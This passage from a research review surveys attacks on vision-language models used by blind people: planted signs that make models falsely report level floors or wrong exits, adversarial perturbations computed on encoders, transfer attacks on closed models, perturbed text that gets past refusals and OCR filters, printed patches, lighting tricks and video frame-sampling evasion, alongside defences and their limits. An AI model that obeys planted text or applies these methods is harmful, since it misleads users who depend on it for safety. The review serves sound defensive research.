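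To find such texts, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write short candidates that suited each scene, then tested them on 600 digital images, 100 for each scenario. Success rates reached 96%. For the physical tests, they printed the selected texts, placed them in real indoor settings and took more than 200 photographs, varying the distance from 1 to 2.5 metres as well as the lighting, the viewing angle and the position of the text.

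Some texts were in Chinese or German, and others were in fluorescent ink visible only under ultraviolet light. Both methods would help an attacker avoid being noticed by sighted people nearby. Foreign-language texts may not work equally well on every model. In Ling and colleagues' tests, switching from English to Chinese reduced the success rate from 95% to 88% for GPT-4o, but from 98% to 19% for GPT-4 Turbo. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026) reports that VLMs also miss text that people can read, picking up only one of two legible layers.

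### Physical results by task and model

The table shows attack success rates in bright photographs taken within two metres, rounded to whole percentages.

| Model | Refusal | Wrong exit | False assurance about stairs | Negative view of a person | Negative view of an event | Offensive word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 69% | 8% | 27% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 42% | 96% | 62% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
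| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 31% | 77% | 100% | 0% | 19% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0% | 4% | 19% | 0% | 19% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 23% | 88% | 77% | 4% | 19% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4% | 54% | 0% | 92% | 31% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 0% | 62% | 54% | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 4% | 27% | 8% | 0% | 27% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31% | 0% | 62% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15% | 0% | 23% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
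| Llama 4 Scout | 42% | 31% | 69% | 0% | 12% | 2% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0% | 35% | 0% | 0% | 8% | 0% |

The stairs scenario is the most worrying for a blind pedestrian. The planted text produced false assurance in every test of Qwen3-VL-235B, in 88% of tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and in 61.5% of tests of both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. It never succeeded against Gemini 3 Flash. Nearly all the published rates are multiples of 1/26, which suggests about 26 photographs per scenario. If so, 61.5% is 16 of 26 photographs, and a zero rate in so small a test doesn't establish that a model is safe.

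A model that resists misleading text in one scenario can still fail in others. Gemini 3 Flash gave no false assurance about stairs, but it gave the wrong exit direction in 54% of tests and a negative description of a person in 92%. Claude Sonnet 4 never gave the wrong exit direction but often gave false assurance about stairs. Reporting only an average across scenarios would hide these differences.

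Larger models tended to be more vulnerable. The rate of false assurance about stairs was 100% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B and 19% for the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B. This seems to conflict with Deng and colleagues, who found that text preference in LLaVA-NeXT fell from 85.5% to 67.6% as the language model grew from 7 to 34 billion parameters. The difference may be due to how the models received the text. Deng and colleagues supplied typed text, which small models could read easily, whereas a printed sign can mislead a model only if the model manages to read it.

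The tables don't include error rates for the same scenes without planted text, so some of the low rates could include mistakes the VLMs would have made anyway. Such mistakes could account for one or two wrong answers out of 26, but they are unlikely to explain why a model reports safe ground in every photograph.

Distance had the strongest effect of the physical conditions tested. Across all six scenarios, increasing the distance from one metre to 2.5 metres reduced Qwen3-VL-235B's rate from 66.7% to 28.6%, Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 50.0% to 28.6%, and GPT-4o's from 26.2% to zero. Lighting and angle mattered less. Dim light reduced Qwen3-VL-235B's rate from 55.4% to 48.2%, and an oblique view reduced it from 61.2% to 51.8%. Distance may give users little protection, because someone walking towards a sign brings the camera closer to it, and someone reading a package holds it within arm's reach.

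The paper's abstract puts the highest real-world success rate at 60%, although several entries in the table are 100%. The 60% is probably an average across scenarios, whereas each 100% entry describes a single scenario under favourable conditions. The body of the paper doesn't explain the 60%, but the closest figure is 61.2%, the average for Qwen3-VL-235B over all six scenarios in photographs taken from the front. If so, the success rate in the stairs scenario can exceed 60%, and the 100% entries don't represent a general rate for smart glasses.

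### Whether the user hears where a claim came from

In the paper's navigation example, the exit is on the left and the planted text is meant to make the model answer "right". The attack counts as successful only if the model gives that answer without attributing it to the text. GPT-5.2 judged the answers.

Blind users benefit when a tool attributes written claims to their source. If it reports, "A notice on the wall claims the floor ahead is level," the listener knows the claim comes from a notice and can ask whether the camera also shows steps. If it reports only, "The floor ahead is level," it presents a stranger's claim as its own observation, and a blind user has only that wording to go on.

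An answer that names its source can still mislead. If the tool reads out the notice but never mentions the stairs, the description is dangerously incomplete, yet the scoring rule could still count the attack as failed. The published rates may therefore understate how often planted text leads to misleading output.

Models misled by text in the camera's view often have enough information to identify that text as the basis for their answers. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, put printed notes in front of a camera and asked general VLMs to plan how a robot arm should sort fruit and vegetables. The models had to give a brief reason for each decision, and in 99.9% of the successful attacks that reason mentioned the note. A visual description tool that gives short spoken answers might leave out the reason, so the listener would not hear about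 the note. Developers could reduce this risk by requiring the tool to mention any written sign or note that its answer depends on, though none of these studies tested that with blind users.

### A filter that blurs suspicious text

Li and colleagues built a filter called TaCo-Guard, which changes the photograph before the VLM receives it. Text-recognition software finds the words in the picture. A separate language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then gives each piece of text a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to act as a malicious instruction. The filter blurs any text that scores above 0.7 and leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. Because it works outside the VLM, an app maker can use it with a closed model.

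The filter greatly reduced false assurance about stairs:

| Model | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 100% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 100% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88% | 8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 69% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62% | 23% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 62% | 4% |

The filter also cut the rate of wrong exit directions from 100% to 12% for Qwen3-VL-235B and from 54% to 8% for Gemini 3 Flash. It had little effect on a few weaker attacks; for example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate of negative event descriptions fell only from 19% to 15%. Even where the filter worked well, a rate of 12% on stairs would still be far too high for a tool people use to decide where to walk.

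A second defence works inside the VLM. It compares the encoder's outputs for the original and filtered photographs and finds patches where they differ unusually widely. It then moves each of these patches partway towards its filtered version by replacing v with v + α(c − v). Here v is the list of numbers for the patch in the original photograph, c is the corresponding list for the filtered one, and α is between 0 and 1 and depends on how far the two lists differ.

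Li and colleagues tested the internal defence on two open models in the exit scenario. The attack success rate fell from 34.6% to 7.6% for Llama 3.2 11B and from 3.8% to zero for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The external filter alone achieved the same rates on the same models and task, so the experiment doesn't show that the internal defence adds any benefit. The internal defence also needs access to the encoder, so an app built on someone else's closed model can't use it.

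### Reading print aloud while ignoring a planted text

A filter for a visual description tool has to let the user hear the print they asked about. Useful print often contains instructions, such as a notice to use another door, a warning not to enter a building site, or directions on a medicine bottle. A filter that scores text for instructions might blur some of these. Li and colleagues describe the effect on normal use as limited, but they don't report how often the filter blurred harmless text or how well the models read ordinary print afterwards.

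Even a small rate of false alarms would matter because planted texts are probably rare. Suppose that one text in 10,000 is planted, and that a filter catches 90% of planted texts but also blurs 1% of harmless ones. In a million texts, it would catch 90 attacks and blur about 10,000 harmless texts, or roughly 111 harmless texts for each attack caught. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show why developers need to measure false alarms as well as blocked attacks.

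Blurring also creates a particular danger for blind users. VLMs often guess at print they can't read, as they did with Garg and colleagues' product photographs, so a model could invent a dose when a medicine label is blurred. It would be safer for the tool to tell the user it has hidden some text and offer to read it aloud, word for word. This is an inference from the two sets of results, and Li and colleagues didn't test it.

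An attacker who knows about the filter could write text that doesn't resemble an attack. The scorer is a text-only language model, so it scores the words without seeing the scene. A short notice that the floor is level would get the same score in a corridor without steps, where it is true, as at the top of a staircase, where it is false, so no scoring threshold can separate the two cases. An attacker could also test drafts against the filter, since anyone can download the scorer, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

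Ling and colleagues found evidence of the same weakness when they tested defences. When they masked only words on a list of suspicious terms, the attack often still worked, because it didn't depend on openly malicious language. Masking all text gave the strongest protection but removed the signs that people need. Samarakoon and colleagues stopped every attack by masking text, but warned that this may harm tasks that involve reading labels. Li and colleagues didn't test their filter against an attacker who had adapted to it, and acknowledge that it needs testing against more varied attacks.

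Another approach is to train the model to weigh text and images better. Deng and colleagues trained LLaVA-NeXT-7B on 1,000 additional examples, including some with misleading text. Its accuracy with misleading text rose from 28.7% to 71.3%, while its accuracy without added text fell only slightly, from 79.5% to 77.5%. However, its accuracy with correct text also fell, from 92.3% to 87.6%, so a tool for blind users trained this way could make less use of accurate signs.

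A tool might instead ignore text when a user asks whether the floor is clear, and read it when the user asks about a label. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes a vision encoder that could support this, because it can represent either the printed words or the rest of the picture, according to an instruction. Telling it to ignore text made it more resistant to misleading stickers. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) proposes an encoder defence that needs no retraining, and tests it on object recognition and visual questions. Neither approach was designed for visual description tools.

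That wouldn't solve the problem of exits. To answer a question about the way out, the tool can't safely ignore either the sign or the layout of the building. It could answer twice, once with the text visible and once with it masked, and tell the user when a claim depends entirely on a sign. The user would then know that nothing else in the camera's view supported the direction. This would take longer and require a second request to the model, and nobody appears to have tested it in an assistive product.

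Burbano and colleagues argue that filtering will never be enough in open public places, because a system there sometimes has to follow strangers' instructions, such as a road worker's sign. They want the model to judge whether an instruction is appropriate in its surroundings. For a visual description tool, this would mean checking a notice about level ground against the visible steps. GPT-4o's answer to the robot-car sign shows that a model can detect the danger and still give the sign more weight.

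### How far the results apply to current tools

*Devil in the Lens* tested fairly controlled indoor scenes and, by its own account, mostly noticeable and explicit text. Researchers who knew where the planted text was took the photographs. A blind user might accidentally cut the text out of the frame, or capture the text and miss the stairs. No blind people took part, so the study measured false answers but not whether users would detect them. A user with a white cane may find the first step even when the glasses give a false answer, but may have no immediate way to check a wrong exit direction.

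No one seems to have independently repeated the glasses experiment as of early October 2026. The closest later physical test is the robot study that Samarakoon and colleagues published in August. Across 20 different notes, attacks succeeded in 27.0% of trials on GPT-4o, 29.4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% on Qwen3-VL-32B. Li and colleagues, by contrast, found high success rates for other models in the Qwen3 family, so neither study alone is a good basis for ranking model families by security. The two studies also differ in task, camera position and scoring.

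In Samarakoon and colleagues' robot tests, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 41.2% of trials when the operator's command spelled out the complete sorting rule, compared with 21.3% when the command was simple. Developers therefore can't assume that longer, clearer instructions will make a tool ignore planted text. The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) lists further attacks on robots and navigation systems, but some were tested only in simulation.

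The newest Google model in the glasses study was Gemini 3 Flash, and the OpenAI models were GPT-4o and its smaller version. Models released since then may read signs more accurately, which would raise the attack's success rate, but they may also be better at recognising a planted instruction, which would lower it. There seem to be no published tests of planted text against Be My AI, Guided Vision or the assistant on Meta's glasses.

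## Altered images, objects and lighting

A false sign misleads a model because the model can read it. An attacker can also change how a model describes an image that contains no words, by making small colour changes across the whole image (an adversarial perturbation), sticking a printed patch on an object, or shining coloured light on the object.

Perturbations require control over an image's pixels, so they suit files such as product photographs, social media posts and scanned letters. They achieve the highest success rates. An attacker can't set the pixels in the user's own camera view, but can use patches and light to alter what the camera captures.

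### How a perturbation changes the description

Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, made a general VLM describe a photograph of a military tank as an ambulance. Their attacker has a copy of the model's vision encoder. The attacker first runs a photograph of an ambulance through the encoder, and the resulting numbers become the target. Next, the attacker runs the tank photograph through it and calculates, for each colour value of each pixel, whether a slight increase or decrease would bring the output closer to the target. All the values then move a small step in the useful direction, and the calculation starts again. In symbols:

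δ* = arg min D(E(x + δ), E(x_t)), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the tank photograph, x_t is the ambulance photograph, E is the encoder and δ is the change added to the tank photograph. D measures how far apart the two encoder outputs are, and ε limits the size of the change. The calculation does not use the language model, which describes an ambulance because the encoder output it receives is similar to that for the ambulance photograph.

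The attack takes little computation because it works on the encoder alone, which holds only 1.6–18% of the parameters in the four models tested. For the open model Qwen2.5-VL-3B, making an altered image took about 100 seconds on one high-end processor. Running the calculation through the whole model took more than 20 minutes and still failed.

### What the size limit means

A digital photograph stores each pixel as a red, a green and a blue value, usually from 0 to 255. If the limit on changes, ε, is 16, a red value of 120 must stay between 104 and 136. If repeated steps would take it to 170, the attacker's program sets it to 136. Papers often write this limit as 16/255, or about 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1. The limit applies to ‖δ‖∞, the largest change to any single value, so all three million values in a one-megapixel photograph can change by the full amount.

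Such small changes matter because the attacker coordinates them. A much simplified encoder might multiply each of the three million values by either 0.001 or −0.001 and add up the results. An attacker who knows the signs can shift every value by 0.063 in the direction that raises the total, for a combined increase of 3,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.063, or about 189. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out and typically shifts the total by about 0.11. Real encoders are more complicated, but this is roughly why a model that handles grainy photographs can fail on a perturbation that looks like grain.

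The limit on the size of a perturbation matters only if a sighted person might see the file. Otherwise, the attacker can send a real photograph of whatever they want the model to describe, such as an ambulance. Judging by how people use these files, perturbations are most useful where blind and sighted people see the same picture, as with a shop listing that moderators check or a scanned letter that a relative may look at later. A sighted person might only glance at some pictures, so a security test should include changes well above the usual limits.

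Zini and colleagues tried three limits on 1,000 randomly chosen pairs of images. The table shows how often the model described the target image instead of the original:

| Open model | ε = 0.05 (about 13 of 255) | ε = 0.10 (about 26 of 255) | ε = 0.20 (51 of 255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 41.2% | 47.1% | 45.9% |
| FastVLM-7B | 26.4% | 27.7% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9.2% | 20.9% | 25.0% |
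| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2.0% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

Raising the perturbation limit made the attack much more effective against Qwen2.5-VL-3B but no more effective against Phi-3.5-Vision. The paper calls the perturbations imperceptible, but a change of 51 levels would probably be visible, especially on a plain wall or a white label.

Attacks meant only to make the description wrong, without a chosen false meaning, succeeded at least 93% of the time on all four models, even at the smallest limit. That includes Phi-3.5-Vision, which almost never described the attacker's target. A small language model judged whether two descriptions differed in meaning. The paper doesn't report how often this judge would find a difference between two descriptions of the same unaltered picture, so some of the 93% may be judging error. Even so, a low success rate for chosen meanings doesn't make a model safe for someone who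 needs a true description.

These were white-box attacks, and the study didn't test transfer to other models, so its rates apply directly only to products built on the same encoders.

### Altered pictures in a shop listing

Paredes La Torre (2026), in *Adversarial attacks against Modern Vision-Language Models*, built a mock online shop with altered product photographs. A general-purpose VLM received screenshots of the shop and had to buy the item named in a command. A blind shopper who uses a tool to describe a listing relies on a similar reading of the page, but the study did not involve blind people or assistive products.

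The limit was 16/255, and each condition had 630 trials. The first two attacks had white-box access and worked through the whole model. The third had no access to the model's weights and relied on four versions of CLIP, a widely used family of open vision encoders.

| Condition | Wrong purchases, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Wrong purchases, Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 9.8% | 1.7% |
| Basic iterative method | 52.6% | 6.5% |
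| Projected gradient descent | 53.8% | 7.7% |
| CLIP-based attack | 66.9% | 15.5% |

The paper reports the last three rows as attack success rates, but they include every wrong purchase, even those the model would have made without an attack. Subtracting the errors on unaltered pictures leaves 43 to 57 percentage points due to the attacks for LLaVA and 5 to 14 for Qwen. The CLIP-based attack probably did best against LLaVA because LLaVA's encoder is a CLIP model.

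Qwen's low rates may partly reflect weak attacks. The two white-box attacks targeted the whole model, an approach that failed on the smaller Qwen model in Zini and colleagues' test. Zini and colleagues' encoder-only attack made that smaller model give a wrong description 93.7% of the time. These figures don't contradict each other, because the studies differ in model size, task and scoring, and the shop's pictures were only part of a larger screenshot. But a developer who ran only the two whole-model attacks could easily conclude that Qwen was much safer than it is.

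### Making one part of a picture go undescribed

An attacker can also make a VLM miss part of an image. *VIP* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to hide a chosen region of a picture from a VLM while people can still see it. The method is meant to protect privacy by letting people share photographs without AI models reading the sensitive parts. An attacker might try to use it to hide a safety warning in a product photograph or a clause in a scanned contract.

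The method targets the encoder's attention step, which updates each image patch with information from the others. Patch j contributes A_ij · v_j to patch i, where v_j is the information from patch j and A_ij is its weight in the update. The attacker adjusts the image to make both A_ij and v_j as small as possible for every patch j in the chosen region, so little information about that region reaches the rest of the encoder.

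The researchers tested 1,000 photographs in which the models had detected the chosen object. After the change, they asked each model whether the object was in the picture. LLaVA-1.5 still detected it in 1.7% of cases, BLIP-2 in 6.1% and InstructBLIP in 10.5%. All three are older open models, and the attacker had white-box access to their encoders.

Those rates come from tests that did not limit the size of the changes, which were sometimes visible, mostly in plain areas. With a limit of 20/255, BLIP-2 still detected 30.8% of the objects and InstructBLIP 39.6%, so it was considerably harder to hide objects without leaving marks that a sighted person could see.

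These results are more worrying for blind users because the tests used a direct question. Someone who suspects that a description is incomplete will usually ask one, such as whether the packet carries a warning, and in most of these tests the model would have answered no.

The study provides less evidence about small details, because the hidden region covered more than 60% of the picture on average. The hidden content was objects rather than print, and the descriptions of what remained often differed noticeably from the originals. Nobody seems to have tested whether the method can hide one line of a label without changing the rest of the description.

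### Transfer to closed commercial models

Perturbations computed on open encoders often transfer to closed models, probably because encoders trained on similar pictures and captions represent them in similar ways. A perturbation that moves a picture's representation towards "ambulance" in several open encoders has a fair chance of doing the same in an encoder the attacker has never seen.

The main obstacle to transferring an attack to another model is that the perturbation can exploit quirks of the encoder used to compute it. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, found that slightly shifting a picture's crop greatly changed which pixel adjustments looked useful. They averaged the calculation over many crops, which kept the adjustments that worked for most of them. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented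 Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, also varied brightness and colour balance to make the perturbation less dependent on any single encoder.

The newest measured attack success rates are high. Zhao, Li and colleagues' attack succeeded in 60% of cases against GPT-6 Astra, 61% against GPT-6.1 Sol and 97% against Claude Sonnet 5.5. Their group's previous method had reached 40%, 40% and 85% on the same models. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on the newer Claude 4.7.

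These rates depend heavily on what counts as success. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) includes a strict test that counts an attack as successful only if the similarity score between the model's answer and the attacker's target is at least 0.9. The paper's attack met this threshold in 3.8% of cases on GPT-5.4, 4.0% on Gemini 3 Flash and 12.1% on Claude Opus 4.6. The average similarity for Claude Opus 4.6 was 0.61, which suggests that many answers moved towards the target without matching it closely.

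The strict rates are the better guide when an attacker needs one specific false output, such as a particular price. But any false description can harm a blind user, so the looser rates are closer to the user's risk, though neither measures it directly.

An attacker may not need a separate calculation for each picture. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) describes one reusable pattern for each target meaning. These patterns succeeded in 61.7% of cases on GPT-4o and 56.7% on Gemini 2.0 when added to pictures that the attacker hadn't used to compute them. A dishonest seller could, in principle, add the same pattern to every picture in a catalogue.

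Some altered images also mislead models after a normal upload. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in their ordinary browser interfaces, all described an altered picture of a panda as a dog and an altered picture of a pizza in terms of elephants. These are selected examples, so they don't measure how often the attack works, but they show that a blind user who checks a picture with a second AI tool could hear the same false description twice, even if the tools come from different companies.

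All these results are for general models. An assistive app adds its own instructions and may resize or compress the picture. There seem to be no published tests of whether the attacks transfer to Be My AI, Seeing AI or Guided Vision.

### Text that only the model can read

A planted sign fails if it is too small or blurred for the model to read. The technology company Cisco used perturbations to overcome this. Balakrishnan and Mendapara published the work in late April 2026 as *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, and Cisco explains it in a blog post, *Reading Between the Pixels*.

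The researchers chose 50 harmful requests that GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had both followed as typed text but not as degraded pictures of the same text. They then changed the pictures by at most 12.5% of the colour range (about 32 of 255) to bring four open models' representations of each picture closer to those of the original text. They had no access to the models under attack. The success rate rose from 0% to 28% for Claude on heavily blurred text, and from 0% to 16% for GPT-4o on text turned sideways. The starting rates were 0% partly because the researchers chose requests that had already failed as pictures, and a second attempt with the unaltered pictures might occasionally have worked.

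The perturbation made the text readable to the model. On blurred text, Claude's empty replies fell from 39 of 50 to 14. On very small text, GPT-4o's reading failures fell from 35 to 10, but its refusals rose from 10 to 28, and only one attack succeeded. The perturbation also made the model less likely to refuse. With sideways text, Claude's refusals fell from 27 to 19.

Refusals would probably protect a blind user less than they protected GPT-4o in Cisco's testing. A false claim that a floor is level or a food is free of nuts isn't a harmful request, so a model has no obvious reason to refuse it. A model that can read the claim may well repeat it. Cisco didn't test such claims.

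Cisco warns that such pictures could get past filters that rely on text-recognition software. The blurring filter that Li and colleagues tested on photographs from smart glasses would have this problem, because it can only blur words that the software has found. A sighted friend who looked at the picture might see only a smudge.

### Patches and light in front of the camera

A camera would blur away a change of a few colour levels, so attackers targeting the user's camera view make a stronger change in one place and design it to work across different angles, distances and lighting.

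In *Spatial-Spectral Homogeneous Attacks on Physical-World Large Vision-Language Models*, a paper from the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Liu, Chen and Hu altered ordinary pictures, such as one of a dog, to make printed patches designed to make a model give a chosen answer. The attacker needs no access to the model's internals, but sends it up to 10,000 queries and adjusts the patch according to the replies. The researchers pasted the patches into real scenes and took 100 photographs. Four open models gave exactly the target answer, "I don't know", in 71.5–75.7% of tests. The rates were 12 to 14 percentage points higher with digital images.

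A blind user who hears "I don't know" at least knows there is no description and can try again or call a volunteer. A plausible false description would be more dangerous. The researchers made the models report a photo of a cat in digital tests, but with printed patches they tried only "I don't know" and a threatening sentence. The models (LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4, Flamingo and BLIP-2) are several generations old, and a commercial service might notice or block thousands of near-identical queries.

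An attacker can change how a scene looks by shining light on it, without attaching anything to it. In *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) projected a small triangle using a flashlight and a coloured plastic sheet. They used a search program to choose the triangle's position, shape and colour so that a vision encoder would be less confident about the object in view. The attacker needs access to the encoder's scores and can't choose what the model will report instead.

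In digital simulations, the triangle reduced LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on questions about images from 68% to 24%, and LLaVA-1.6's from 64% to 26%. An earlier attack that imitates natural patches of light reduced these models' accuracy by at most one percentage point, so choosing the triangle carefully seems to matter more than just adding a bright spot.

With the real flashlight, models mistook a backpack for a vase and a computer mouse for a remote control. But the results with real light didn't closely match the simulations. The encoder that LLaVA uses lost the most accuracy in simulation, falling from 93% to 11%, yet it was among the harder encoders to mislead with the flashlight. The researchers also fixed the phone to a tripod and calculated the light for that view. A blind person's phone or glasses move constantly, so an attacker would have to find a triangle that worked from many positions,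 which the study didn't attempt.

### Defences and their costs

Adversarial training shows a model altered images during training, together with the correct answers. It looks for model settings θ that solve:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of loss(f_θ(q, x + δ), y) ]

For each training image x, the inner part finds the change δ that most increases the model's error. The outer part adjusts the model, f_θ, to give the correct answer y anyway. If finding δ takes ten steps, each example needs roughly eleven rounds of calculation instead of one. Zini and colleagues also cite earlier findings that making a model resistant to perturbations can reduce its accuracy on ordinary images. There seem to be no published figures for the extra calculation or the loss of accuracy in a visual description tool.

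Adversarial training mainly protects against the kinds and sizes of change used in training. There is no particular reason to expect a model trained with ε = 4/255 to withstand a bright sticker or a triangle of light. Most app makers can't use this defence, because they don't control the training of the closed models they rely on.

An app maker can change the picture before sending it, for example by slightly rotating, resizing or compressing it, in the hope of disrupting the pattern. Another option is software that looks for suspicious patches. Liu and colleagues tested both approaches on LLaVA-1.5, against their own patch and an older attack called Anydoor:

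| Defence | Success of Anydoor | Success of Liu and colleagues' patch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 87.5% |
| Random changes to the picture | 61.6% | 82.5% |
| PatchCleanser | 72.6% | 86.2% |
| Jedi, which looks for unusually complex areas | 31.8% | 80.7% |
| Detection by compression | 27.9% | 78.4% |

The last three rows may use a slightly different measure of success, so small differences mean little. Even so, Jedi and the compression method stopped more than half of the Anydoor attacks but did little against a patch designed to blend in with its surroundings and withstand changes to the picture. Testing a defence only against older attacks can therefore greatly overstate how well it works.

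Liu and colleagues don't report how these defences affected ordinary pictures. A loss of accuracy on those pictures could be serious for blind users. A transformation strong enough to remove a perturbation could also damage small print, much as blur did in Garg and colleagues' product photographs. Developers would need to measure both effects on photographs taken by blind people, because the damage wouldn't show up in tests on clean images.

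A simpler precaution, when the user has the letter or product at hand, is to photograph it instead of opening the picture that someone sent. The attacker can then no longer control individual pixels and has to rely on methods that work through a camera. An app could suggest taking a new photo when a user asks about a downloaded picture of a medicine packet or a bill, though this wouldn't help with a listing for something the user hasn't bought.

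## Attacks on video and live camera assistance

A blind user who asks an AI tool to describe a two-minute video gets an answer based on a small part of it. The software picks a few still frames and compresses each one, and the language model may make little use of what remains. An attacker can exploit each of these steps to keep something out of the description. With a live camera, even a correct warning can arrive too late to help.

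### How a video becomes a few compressed frames

Two minutes of ordinary video contain about 3,600 frames. *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists how 17 systems sample frames. Most take either a fixed number, such as 8, 16 or 32, or one or two per second.

If software spreads 16 frames evenly from the start of a two-minute video to the end, it takes one every eight seconds. A four-second event can begin just after one frame and end before the next. For an event that lasts d seconds and starts at a random moment, with Δ seconds between frames, the chance that no frame shows it is roughly:

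P(missed) = 1 − d/Δ, if d is less than Δ

Here the chance of missing the event is 1 − 4/8, or one half. In a 20-minute video, 16 frames are 80 seconds apart, so the chance rises to 95%.

Compression causes the next loss of information. A language model can accept only a limited number of tokens, the units into which software divides text and images. With N frames, P tokens per frame, L tokens of text and a limit of B, the input has to satisfy N · P + L ≤ B. A frame might start as a 14 × 14 grid of 196 tokens, so 64 frames would need 12,544 tokens, which exceeds a limit of 8,192. Merging each block of four tokens into one leaves 49 per frame and 3,136 in total. An object that covers 4% of the frame then shrinks from about eight tokens to about two, and those may also contain some of the background.

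The language model can also fail to use information that survives compression. Cao and colleagues compared the open model LLaVA-Video-7B with its vision encoder on videos with and without harmful clips. The two did about equally well on harmless videos, but the full model recognised far fewer of the harmful ones. The encoder had evidently captured evidence that the full model didn't use in its answer.

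A person using live camera assistance can keep walking between the system's checks of the camera view. There seem to be no published figures for how often Guided Vision makes these checks, but *ForeSightGuide* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that checks for obstacles every 0.65 seconds and gives advice from a VLM every 3 seconds. At an assumed walking speed of one metre per second, its user covers 0.65 metres between checks and 3 metres between pieces of advice. *EgoPro-Bench* (2026), a test of unprompted assistance, instructs the model to alert a blind user when an obstacle is within 3 metres. With advice every 3 seconds, a user walking at that speed could come within 3 metres of an obstacle just after one piece of advice and reach it as the next is due.

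A step or a bollard usually stays in view for several checks as the user approaches, but a brief event, such as a cyclist crossing the path or a door swinging open, is more likely to happen between checks and be missed.

### Recorded videos with content the model leaves out

Cao and colleagues tested three ways of adding harmful content to a video so that sighted viewers would see it clearly but a model would fail to report it. They replaced four seconds of the video with another clip, placed a clip a fifth of the frame's height and width in the bottom-right corner of every frame, or laid a half-transparent clip over the whole video. None of these methods requires an attacker to have access to the model or send it test queries.

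The researchers used 200 ordinary videos and clips of violence, crime and pornography. They asked five open models directly whether each video contained the type of content they had added, and counted every "no" as an omission. The table shows the average omission rate over the three types:

| Model | Four seconds replaced | Clip in the corner | Half-transparent overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 95% | 90% | 82% |
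| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 100% | 71% | 100% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-32B | 93% | 79% | 76% |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 97% | 99% | 93% |
| ShareGPT4Video | 98% | 98% | 95% |

A model that answered "yes" had not necessarily understood the event. For one video lasting 1 minute 52 seconds, a model acknowledged a crime but placed it 59 minutes in and described a woman in a hospital instead of the theft. A blind user who asked a follow-up question could be misled again.

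The study used general models and didn't test walking hazards. Models may treat sexual or violent material differently from a wet floor, so the rates don't measure how often an assistive tool would miss a hazard. They are more relevant to someone checking whether a video is suitable to show a child or forward to colleagues.

### How much sampling explains

Gaps between frames can't fully explain why the attacks worked. With frames taken eight seconds apart, a four-second replacement clip would be missed about half the time, but the attack succeeded in at least 93% of cases on every model. The corner clip and the overlay appeared in every frame, so gaps can't explain why the models omitted them. Compression could explain much of the corner result, but it is a poor explanation for the overlay, which filled the whole picture.

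Some models may also tend to answer "no" regardless of the input. LLaVA-Video's omission rate fell below 20% for all three types of content once the corner clip reached half the frame's height and width, so it could recognise the content when it was large enough. VideoLLaMA2 and ShareGPT4Video hardly improved when the clip grew to 30% of the height and width, and the test with larger clips covered only LLaVA-Video. It is therefore hard to tell whether the attack was effective against those two models or whether they generally fail to recognise the content.

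Sampling more frames may not solve the problem either. The paper lists LLaVA-Video as taking one frame per second, which would give it about four frames from a four-second clip, yet the model missed 95% of the replaced clips. If the experiment used that setting, four of the 120 frames from a two-minute video were not enough to change the answer.

### Attacks on question-guided frame selection

Some newer systems choose frames according to the user's question. A small model scores each frame's relevance to the question, and the system keeps the N highest-scoring frames. If the user asks about violence, this method favors violent frames, so simply inserting a clip is a much less effective attack.

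*Poisoning Prompt-Guided Sampling in Video Large Language Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents PoisonVID, an attack on these scores. The attacker changes the colour values in the harmful clip by at most 8 levels out of 255, to make its frames appear irrelevant to questions about what they show. Despite its name, the attack doesn't alter the training data. The attacker computes the changes using publicly available models, and needs neither the user's exact question nor access to the target system.

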